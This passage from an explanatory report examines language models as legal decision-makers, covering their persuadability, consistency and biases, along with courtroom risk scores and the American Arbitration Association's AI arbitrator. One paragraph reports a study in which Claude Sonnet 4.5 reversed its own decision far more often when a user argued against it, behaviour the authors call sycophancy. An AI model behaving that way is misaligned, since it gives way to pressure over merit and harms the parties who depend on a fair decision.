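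Strict rule-following has mixed effects on people who rarely go to court. A judge who ignores character would protect a tenant with a criminal record or an unlikeable manner. But Galanter argued that repeat players can shape the rules themselves. A company that has lobbied for a damages cap benefits fully only if judges apply the cap. GPT-5 applied it whenever the law required, which cost the injured woman $500,000 each time, while many of the human judges avoided applying it.

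### Measuring persuadability

Klerman and Spamann wrote the briefs for both sides, so the accident experiment did not pit a good lawyer against a poor one. Suttle and Lillis (2026) came closer to doing so in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*. They measured persuadability, which is how far a judge's decision changes with the advocate's skill when the case stays the same.

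The experiment used 15 real appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. These were deliberately hard cases, in which competent lawyers could support either side. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, and each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The AI judges were 20 model configurations, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning. In each trial, a judge read a summary of the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and chose a winner. The experiment produced about 24,000 decisions.

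Chance determined which advocate argued which side, so no advocate got the stronger side more often than the others except by luck. If a judge ignored the arguments, each advocate would win about half of its trials. Suttle and Lillis therefore score a judge on each pair of advocates as follows:

pairwise persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials that each advocate won against the other, and n is the number of trials between them. The score equals the more successful advocate's win rate minus 0.5. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means that the two did equally well, and 0.5 means that one of them won every time, whichever side it argued.

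All 20 judges were persuadable to some extent. In each judge's most uneven pair of advocates, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Averaged over all the pairs, the more successful advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time.

### What a low score can hide

A judge can get a low score because it reaches its own decision on the case and sticks to it, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and chooses almost at random. The formula does not separate these two reasons, so Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests. In one, they swapped the order of the two sides. In the other, they first asked each judge to decide without any arguments, then gave it the case again with an argument only for the side it had rejected.

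The table shows the results for six of the judges. The first column comes from trials in which the advocates knew only the facts and the legal question. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the later tests.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate, most uneven pair | Result changed when the sides swapped order | Answer changed after an argument for the other side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
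| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

A court that chose an AI judge by persuadability score alone (the first column) would pick GPT-5 nano, the worst judge in the table. Its score is the lowest, which makes it look the most independent. But swapping the order of the arguments changed its decision 58% of the time, more often than if it had decided at random, and it nearly always switched sides after a single argument for the other side. Mistral Small has the same persuadability score as GPT-5.1 but looks much less competent on the other tests.

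One-sided arguments rarely changed the decisions of Gemini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet, which suggests that the models had leanings of their own. Still, the better advocate won about 70% of the time. This is not necessarily a fault, because hearing the parties requires a judge to be open to their arguments.

### The same case, a different answer

The order in which a court receives two arguments should not affect who wins, but some of the changes in the table are probably random. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided these cases repeatedly without any arguments, it gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two runs with that consistency can disagree up to about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so the order of the arguments may have had no effect on Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs should disagree at most about 6% of the time, but its result changed in 18% of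 trials. This comparison is rough because adding arguments may make a model less consistent.

Earlier models were much less stable. In a study cited by Posner and Saran, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to choose between two parties. Even with randomness set to zero, some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions. The larger commercial models that Suttle and Lillis tested gave their usual answer 89% to 97% of the time, and GPT-5 always gave the same answer on the accident case. Stability seems to depend on both the model and the difficulty of the question. The newest models may be even more stable, but on a hard question the losing party could reasonably wonder whether a second run would have changed the result.

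Letting a party reply to a decision can also make some models change it too readily. Suttle and Lillis showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 its own earlier decision and then argued against it as a user would in a conversation. The model changed its answer 55% of the time, compared with 11% when it read the same kind of argument without its earlier decision. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their answers only about 10% of the time.

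*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how well nine models maintain their judgments on 14 general tasks, raises the possibility of systems that let people contest an AI's decision in this way. Its example is an appeal against automated content moderation, in which another AI could argue for the person affected. In a court, a debt buyer could have software challenge every unfavourable draft, while a debtor might not know they could challenge one. The court could reduce this risk by starting a fresh review with both sides' arguments, since the model would then have no single user to agree with.

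### What wins an argument before a model

AI judges seem to respond to sound legal points as well as polished writing. If they rewarded only polish, advocacy would favor whoever could afford the best writer. Suttle and Lillis had AI advocates argue against copies of themselves, where one copy was given the arguments from the real case and the other only the facts. The copy with the arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, though the gain was small and only one result was statistically significant on its own. The gain was larger for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, which suggests that good legal information can partly make up for less skill.

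People and AI judges did not fully agree about which arguments were good. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed with each other on only 100, when chance alone would produce about 90. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges may have been responding to something the graduates did not notice or value.

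The judges also seemed to differ in their preferences. When Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, the side that made more separate points won only about 45% of the time, while the Qwen models favoured the side that made more. Opening with a precedent was correlated with winning under most judges, but with losing under Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Suttle and Lillis warn that the pattern with precedents may reflect which cases had good ones available rather than the judges' preferences.

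If such preferences are real, a company with thousands of decisions from the same model could discover them and change its template to suit them. A legal aid organisation could help tenants in a similar way by collecting results from many cases and sharing what worked.

### How far briefs sway human judges

*Does Lawyering Matter?* (Tippett, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) analysed the briefs in 444 federal employment cases to see what predicted success at summary judgment, when a judge can decide a case without a trial. Citations to earlier cases were the best predictor. Briefs that cited the same cases as other briefs tended to win, while those that relied on unusual ones tended to lose. Sentence length did not predict the result, and words such as "clearly", which writing teachers discourage, were associated with slightly more success. *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal* (Samaha, Heise and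 Sisk, 2020) studied civil appeals in three federal courts and found no evidence that short briefs are more persuasive.

These studies cannot show how much the briefs changed the judges' minds, because a party with a strong case has more good precedents to cite and may find it easier to hire a good lawyer. Suttle and Lillis avoided this problem by assigning advocates to sides at random, but they did not give their 15 cases to human judges. It is therefore still unknown whether language models are easier or harder to persuade than human judges.

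Legal research does seem to matter to both. Tippett and colleagues found this worrying because good research takes a lawyer's time and usually requires a costly database. They proposed a free tool that would compare a draft with successful briefs and suggest cases to cite. An AI advocate can now do some of this work for a person without a lawyer, provided someone checks that the cases it cites exist.

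### Clear and contested questions

The experiments suggest that advocacy matters much less when the law gives a clear answer. In all 200 runs of the accident case, one of the two briefs argued for the wrong state, and GPT-5 rejected it every time. In the 15 split appeals, where the law did not settle the answer, the quality of the argument often decided the outcome.

In an invented example, a company has 10,000 cases before an AI judge. Of these, 9,000 have a clear answer and 1,000 depend on a question that divides experts. A judge as strict as GPT-5 would decide the clear cases the same way whoever wrote the briefs. Suppose the company would win half of the contested cases if both sides had equally good advocates. If it always had the better advocate and won at GPT-5.1's rate in the table, it would win 720 instead of 500. The 220 extra wins are about 2% of all its cases, and some might set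 precedents for later ones.

The company would lose this gain if its opponents used an equally good advocate. Such an advocate could be cheap, since the strongest and weakest in the study were both OpenAI models and differed mainly in age. A tenant with an up-to-date chatbot might argue a contested point almost as well as the landlord's software, but one with an outdated free model could be at a serious disadvantage.

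Even on clear questions, an AI judge's decision depends on the facts it is given. In the accident experiment, GPT-5 received complete findings of fact and every legal source it needed. In a real case, the parties have to supply the facts, and Zhang and colleagues found that even the best models did much worse when decisive facts were missing. A party with a good lawyer would still have an advantage in gathering evidence unless the AI judge asked the right questions itself.

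### Leaning towards one kind of party

A model can also favour one side before anyone has argued. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and about 250 Americans for numerical estimates of what is legally reasonable in 25 situations. Courts often apply this standard, for example to decide how quickly a shop should clean up a spill. The models' answers were mostly within the human range, but they favoured governments, and perhaps companies, more than the human answers did.

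| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Months an employer may stop a former employee from working for a competitor | 6 | 12 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Nearly all the models' answers were that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home, while people tended to want more. Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people than to those of other groups.

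These were one-line questions without facts or arguments, and a model's answers may reflect what the law usually allows better than the average person's do. Twelve months, for instance, may be a common term for a non-compete agreement. But a leaning like this would matter in disputes between individuals and large organisations, which make up much of the civil courts' work. The models' answers were also much more alike than people's. An unusual standard for what counts as a reasonable delay would affect every case a model decided, rather than only the cases of one judge.

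The evidence on gender is more tentative. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) gave four smaller models a Czech divorce case and asked how the parents should divide the children's time. Czech family law is neutral between mothers and fathers. In each version of the case, one parent had a problem, such as heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent. The parents were called either Adam and Eve or Parent 1 and Parent 2, and the models answered each version 20 times.

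On average across nine problems, all four models gave Eve more time when she had the problem than they gave Adam when he had it. The gap was three or four percentage points for GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3, about eight for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 18 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With neutral labels, Claude Haiku's gap fell to three points.

Some individual results are strange enough to need checking. When Eve was violent towards her partner, Claude Haiku gave her 68% of the parenting time on average, but it gave Parent 2, who had the same role in the story, only 30%. The two figures add up to almost 100%, so a mix-up over which parent came first in the ratio could explain the difference. This is hard to check because the researchers did not keep most of the models' full answers. They also ran no significance tests, and they describe their results as preliminary.

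Other characteristics may also matter. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) sets out a broader test of fairness that varies facts about the people working on the case, such as the judge's age, as well as facts about the parties. In Wu's experiment, the severity of simulated jurors depended strongly on the political views they were instructed to hold. Whoever writes an AI judge's instructions may therefore be able to bias its decisions without the parties knowing.

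Irrelevant factors can sway human judges too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research finding that a 10°F rise in temperature reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%, and other work finding that asylum judges were less likely to approve a claim just after approving another. Such effects are hard to detect in a single judge, who decides too few similar cases. But a court could test an AI judge on thousands of invented cases that differ only in a party's name, and publish the results before anyone had to rely on the AI.

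## Risk scores in bail and sentencing: what judges do with them

Criminal courts used statistical predictions long before language models existed, so they offer the longest record of what happens when a machine advises a human judge. A judge may see one risk score at a bail hearing, when deciding whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and another at sentencing.

In these cases the defendant faces the state, which has far more cases than any debt buyer. Bail also creates inequality among defendants. Where release costs money, a person with savings goes home while a person without them stays in jail, even if both face the same charge and pose the same risk. Supporters hoped that scores would let judges release low-risk people without payment. Critics feared that poverty would be counted as a sign of risk, which would put the same people at a disadvantage again.

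### What goes in and what comes out

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the simpler of the two best-known American tools. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, created it in 2013. It uses nine factors, which Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research lists in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020): the defendant's age, a violent current charge, another pending charge, a past misdemeanour conviction, a past felony conviction, a past violent conviction, missed court dates in the last two years, older missed court dates, and a past sentence to incarceration.

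Each factor adds points. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the totals become two scores from one to six, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a flag for a raised risk of violence. The formula is public and does not use race.

A county can apply its own rules to turn the scores into a recommendation, such as cash bail or release without payment. These rules involve a policy choice about how much risk to tolerate, so two counties could agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court and still make different recommendations.

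COMPAS, sold by a company now called Equivant, is much longer. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (2016) describes a test of 137 questions about criminal history, age, work, education, social life, community ties, drug use and beliefs. The company has refused to share the factors and their weights, according to research quoted in *Pretrial Assessments*, a guide from the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies.

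Outsiders disagree about what sort of model COMPAS is. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) calls it black-box machine learning. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on risk scores, cites attempts to reconstruct COMPAS that suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum. The review concludes that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods of this kind.

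These tools predict better than chance, but not very well. A review of six pretrial tools, including these two, found values for the area under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. A value of 0.7 means that if a court picks at random one released defendant who missed court or was rearrested and one who did neither, there is a 70% chance that the first has the higher risk score, compared with 50% for guessing.

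### How poverty gets into a score

Some tools measure poverty almost directly. COMPAS covers work and education, and other pretrial tools often count employment and financial resources, according to *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*. Someone who has moved repeatedly after evictions may also appear to have weak community ties.

The PSA leaves these questions out, but a criminal record can carry some of the same information. The score counts a missed court date regardless of the reason, even if the defendant had no bus fare or childcare, or the notice went to an old address.

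Bail can also raise a defendant's later risk score. Albright cites research finding that detention before trial affects the likelihood of conviction. Suppose two people face the same weak charge and a judge sets bail at $500 for each. One pays and goes home, and the case is eventually dismissed. The other cannot pay and pleads guilty to get out of jail. If both are arrested again, the second person will have a higher score because of that conviction, although the two behaved identically.

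According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the PSA's developers collected 1.5 million cases but could use only about half, because in the rest the defendant had stayed in jail or the records were incomplete. People who could not afford bail are therefore probably under-represented in the data behind the formula. The recorded outcomes are also imperfect, because whether someone is arrested again depends partly on where the police patrol.

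Removing every factor linked to poverty from a risk score would leave little to predict with, and a judge without a score can still see that a defendant has no job or address. So the effect of a score on poor defendants depends on how judges use it.

### A secret formula in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known ruling on whether a judge may use a score that the defendant cannot examine. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but he said he drove it only afterwards. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the assessment and sentenced him to six years in prison.

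Loomis argued that using his COMPAS score at sentencing violated his right to due process, because nobody outside the company could check the formula and because COMPAS took gender into account. All seven justices rejected the appeal. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), they held that a judge may consider the score if he or she observes certain limitations and cautions. The tool's developer has said that he did not design it for sentencing.

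The justices found no violation partly because the sentencing judge had relied on other, independent factors, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. They also warned that Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population and that studies had raised concerns about race, Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reported. One of those studies, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), claimed that COMPAS makes different errors for Black and white defendants, a claim that remains disputed. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

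This reasoning is most convincing if the score made little difference. If Loomis would have received six years anyway, the secrecy did him little harm, but the court also had little reason to consult the score. If scores do lengthen some sentences, those defendants need a way to challenge them. A public defender can recalculate a PSA score by hand and catch a wrongly recorded conviction. Because the COMPAS formula is secret, even an expert hired by a rich defendant can check only the answers entered into it.

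### The New York simulation

The strongest case for risk scores comes from a simulation of bail decisions in New York City. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model to predict what defendants would do if released. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. This made the comparison between judges and the model fairer, because judges who also weighed punishment would have been pursuing a goal that wasn't built into the model.

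The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers got around much of this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Lenient judges released many people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the behaviour of those people shows what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

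Following the model could have cut crime, which here mostly means missing court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Either option could also have reduced racial disparities. Jailing fewer people would matter a great deal to poor defendants, who are the most likely to be in jail because they cannot pay bail.

The judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people arrested for something minor and jailed low-risk people facing a serious charge. Strict judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next-riskiest. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges themselves, presumably because it copied their usual reasoning without their inconsistency.

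Courts have found it hard to reproduce these gains, partly because the simulation replaced judges' decisions with the model's, whereas real judges can ignore a score. The model was also more complex than a sum of nine factors, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence on whether complexity improves predictions of crime.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) also describe a later, more cautious analysis of the same New York data. It estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors, and that an algorithm would improve on the decisions where those errors occurred. Replacing all the judges' decisions had ambiguous results, which depended on how a city weighed jailing people against missed court dates. New York got a new algorithm after the earlier simulation, and Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge funding from the Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit, to build it.

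### Kentucky: advice as cover

According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, Kentucky has used some form of pretrial risk assessment since 1976. In the version it introduced in March 2011, 0–5 points meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. In June 2011 a new policy recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could overrule the recommendation.

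Judges could already see the risk levels before June, so Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. She compared the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not. Decisions to release without money bail rose by about 50% in the first group.

The policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of that increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

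Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a score to see that these people are low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points. Her explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it if a released defendant commits a crime. The opposite error, jailing someone harmless, rarely becomes public.

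Judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk, so Black defendants benefited less from it. The difference came from how judges used the new option the recommendation gave them, not from the score itself.

The effect on jail was also much smaller than the effect on bail decisions. Stevenson and Doleac, in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), reported that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. This can be consistent with Albright's results, because many low-risk defendants would have paid a small bail and gone home anyway. The reform saved them money, which matters to a family short of rent, but didn't reduce the number of people in jail.

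### Virginia: mercy for some

Virginia introduced risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but often departed from the recommendations. The reform did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

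According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, age, marital status and employment predicted whether judges would be more lenient than the tool implied, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than it implied. If judges are more lenient towards people with jobs, an unemployed defendant will fare worse than an employed one with the same score.

A judge can have good reason to overrule a score, because a sentence has purposes besides preventing crime. A judge may think a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 50-year-old but also less to blame. In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that defendants under 23 would have fared worst if judges had fully followed the tool. Their simulations also suggest that following its advice to keep people out of prison would have reduced incarceration and shortened sentences, with slightly more reoffending.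 Judges' discretion therefore led to incarceration for some low-risk people but protected some young people from longer sentences.

Risk scores in Virginia influenced judges less over time. This is evidence against the common fear that judges will gradually come to follow a machine unthinkingly, though a persuasive draft judgment from a language model may affect a busy judge differently from a risk score.

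### The randomised trial in Dane County

Kentucky and Virginia changed other things along with their tools, so researchers had to separate the effects afterwards. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial in which a judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation in about half of the cases and decided the others without them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first randomised trial of such a tool. Greiner also ran the Massachusetts eviction trials.

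The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The researchers calculated the PSA's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not see it. The table compares that recommendation with the judge's decision, using figures from the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024).

| Judge's decision and PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
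| Both favoured release without cash | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge released, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set cash bail, PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in about 70% of cases when the judge didn't see them and 75.5% when the judge did. But the judge set cash bail in about the same share of cases, 25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it. The tool seems to have shifted a few decisions toward cash bail and a few away from it.

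Random assignment also let the researchers test whether the decisions became more accurate. Let *c* be the share of defendants who get cash bail, *m* the share who get release without cash and then miss court, and *p* the share who would miss court if the judge released everyone without cash. The judge correctly identifies *p* − *m* of them, so

unnecessary cash bail = c − (p − m).

Nobody can observe *p*, but randomisation makes it the same on average in the two groups. It therefore cancels out when we compare them:

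change in unnecessary cash bail = change in c + change in m.

Both terms on the right are observable. The same method works for new arrests and for new violent crimes. For all three outcomes, the researchers found no significant change in unnecessary bail, in mistaken releases or in the total number of errors. The results were similar for men and women, and for white and non-white defendants.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. The PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences.

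Following the PSA every time would probably have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, particularly for non-white defendants. Llama 3, an open language model that newer ones have long surpassed, was also too harsh when given the same information.

Whether the judge or the PSA did better depends on how bad one considers each kind of error. For missed court dates, the researchers could conclude that the judge did better only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For new violent crimes, the threshold was 0.35, so they could conclude this even if a mistaken release is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary cash bail.

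These results may be compatible with the New York simulation. The PSA recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the county's judge set it in a quarter. Some of the harshness may therefore come from the county's rules for turning scores into recommendations, and different rules might have worked better. The trial also covers only one county and uses interim data.

Other research is slightly more favorable to scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a combined analysis of 22 studies in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk assessment, which would reduce an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had a modest effect at most on real decisions.

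### The same score for a rich and a poor defendant

The most direct evidence on class comes from an experiment. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 American judges to sentence a fictional defendant who was either relatively poor or relatively affluent. The judges either received a risk assessment or did not.

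Judges were less likely to jail the affluent defendant when they had a risk assessment. The assessment made sentences more severe for the poor defendant, as Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* also reports. So the assessment left the poor defendant worse off relative to the affluent one.

One possible explanation is that risk assessments change how judges interpret poverty. A judge deciding how much to blame a defendant may see poverty as a reason for mercy, but may see it as a sign of future crime when a risk assessment draws attention to that risk.

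If the experiment's four groups were of equal size, each had only 85 judges, so a difference of less than about 15 percentage points between two of them could easily be chance. The judges also responded to short descriptions, without hearing from lawyers or sentencing a real person. But the pattern resembles the one in Virginia, where judges in real cases were more lenient toward people with jobs.

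When judges override a tool's recommendations more often for one group than another, the gap between the groups can widen even if both are released more often. Suppose 100 employed and 100 unemployed defendants all have the same low risk score. Without the tool, a judge releases 60 of the employed defendants and 50 of the unemployed ones without bail. The tool then recommends this for all of them, and the judge agrees for 90 of the employed defendants and 65 of the unemployed ones. The gap has grown from 10 defendants to 25. An audit of the score would miss this, because the difference comes entirely from the judge. To detect it, a court would have to compare its decisions for people with the same score.

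Some overrides improve decisions. In a study of 62 judges summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some judges predicted misconduct better than the algorithm did. These judges were less likely to release people when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. A ban on overrides would therefore remove useful judgment along with prejudice, while unlimited discretion makes a defendant's chances depend on which judge hears the case.

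### What courts use now, and the end of cash bail

Risk scores remain common. As of 2023, Alabama, Colorado and Oregon were among the states using them in some form at sentencing (Stevenson and Doleac, *Online Appendix*, 2023). Courts also continue to commission studies of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Recent ones include Zottola, Desmarais and Chen's *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (2025) and JSP's *Validating the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Multnomah County* (2026), on a county in Oregon.

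A validation tests whether people with higher scores miss court or get rearrested more often. The Dane County trial tested whether judges make better or fairer decisions with the score, which a validation cannot show. The University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* advises against substituting the tool for judgment in individual cases.

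Risk scores can help poor defendants most where a low score means release without cash bail, because a defendant's savings then no longer matter. But a jurisdiction can also stop requiring cash without using scores, and some of the most important recent reforms have changed bail law itself.

Illinois became the first state to end money bail completely in September 2023. Its Pretrial Fairness Act also limited which defendants a judge may detain and required stronger evidence from prosecutors. *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first year average jail populations fell by 14% in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and other urban counties, and by 25% in rural ones. By July 2025 the number of people in jail awaiting trial had risen considerably but was still below its level before the law. The Coalition to End Money Bond,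 a campaign group, says in *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) that the number awaiting trial in jail remains below 2023 levels and that judges now spend more time on each case.

In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, most of the change also came through the courts. The county stopped relying on cash bail for misdemeanours under a 2019 settlement, after its old system was found to deepen poverty while doing little for public safety. A ruling in October 2026 upheld the policy (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*).

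However, changing bail law does not guarantee that fewer people will be jailed. Connecticut reformed bail in 2017, but researchers found no change in the share of defendants held before trial, according to *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same* (Whiting, 2026). Judges who can no longer set bail they know a defendant cannot afford may find another lawful reason to keep that person in jail.

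## Who chooses an AI decision-maker, and who can appeal from it

A judge who sees a risk score still makes the bail decision. Some newer systems draft the decision for a person to check. The best-known system belongs to the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private arbitrations, and is used only if both sides agree. Governments have also automated decisions about people who had no choice, with disastrous results in Australia and Michigan.

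### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association built its AI arbitrator with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consulting firm McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). The association opened the system in November 2025, at first only for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone.

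Suppose a roofer claims $30,000 for extra work and the building's owner refuses to pay. Each side uploads a statement of its position, its evidence and the law it relies on. The AI summarises this material, and the parties can correct the summaries. It then writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues, and the parties can comment on it. After this, they see nothing until the final award. The AI analyses the issues for a human arbitrator, who can give feedback on the analysis. The AI then drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises if needed, signs and issues.

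The parties can check the summaries, which is a useful safeguard. But according to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's page for users, they never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. So they can correct a wrong date in the roofer's invoice, but not a wrong inference from it. They also cannot tell how much of the award the human arbitrator wrote.

The association claims that the system resolves cases 20–25% faster and cuts costs by 35–45%. It has also projected that cases which used to take 60–75 days will take 30–45, according to *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump. That would be a 40–50% reduction, about twice the 20–25% in its other claim. The association now attributes its savings to "early results", but the percentages began as forecasts or test results. Lawyers were already quoting similar percentages as expectations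 in December 2025. As of March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not produced an award, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

Since mid-May 2026 the association has also offered the system for two-party commercial disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Its page lists several industry prizes for the AI arbitrator but doesn't give the number of cases it has handled. The association received 580,000 cases of all kinds in 2025, so even a few thousand AI cases would be a small share.

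Cheaper arbitration could help people with modest claims. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter*, smaller companies and self-represented parties make up nearly 40% of the association's commercial and construction cases. A roofer owed $30,000 may give up if a lawyer and an arbitrator would cost half that. The two sides in such a case are often similar in size, and either can refuse the AI.

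### When one side writes the contract

Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association expects to extend the AI arbitrator to consumer and employment disputes eventually. Consent would mean much less in those disputes. Parties can agree to use the system before any dispute arises, according to Quinn Emanuel. Two construction firms can negotiate such a clause, but a phone customer or a new warehouse worker usually has to accept the company's terms or go elsewhere, and rarely thinks about arbitration when signing.

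Two arbitration lawyers writing for Law360 (2025) expect contracts to start including AI options, with rules on which cases qualify and a right to opt in or out when someone files a claim. They also expect repeat players to run controlled trials of AI arbitration, measure the time, cost and quality, and use it more if it performs well. Such trials are sensible, but they would give a company evidence from hundreds of cases about whether the system suits it, when a customer would have only their own case to go on. The association could reduce this imbalance by requiring that consumers and workers be asked for their consent after the dispute has begun, when they know what is at stake.

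Much of the money saved in employment cases would also go to employers. Alexander Colvin of Cornell University studied the association's employment cases in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011). In 97% of cases that ended in an award after a hearing, the employer paid all the arbitration fees beyond a small filing fee. Those fees averaged $11,070. Workers would gain mainly from faster decisions, since these cases took nearly a year on average, a long time for someone who has lost a job. But lower fees would also weaken mass arbitration, which pressures companies because they owe a fee for every claim.

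### Repeat players before private arbitrators

Galanter argued that repeat players have an advantage even before a neutral judge. Private arbitration may add to this advantage, because the parties help choose the arbitrator, who is paid for each appointment. An arbitrator who rules against a large employer may lose future work, whereas a dismissed worker is unlikely to need an arbitrator again.

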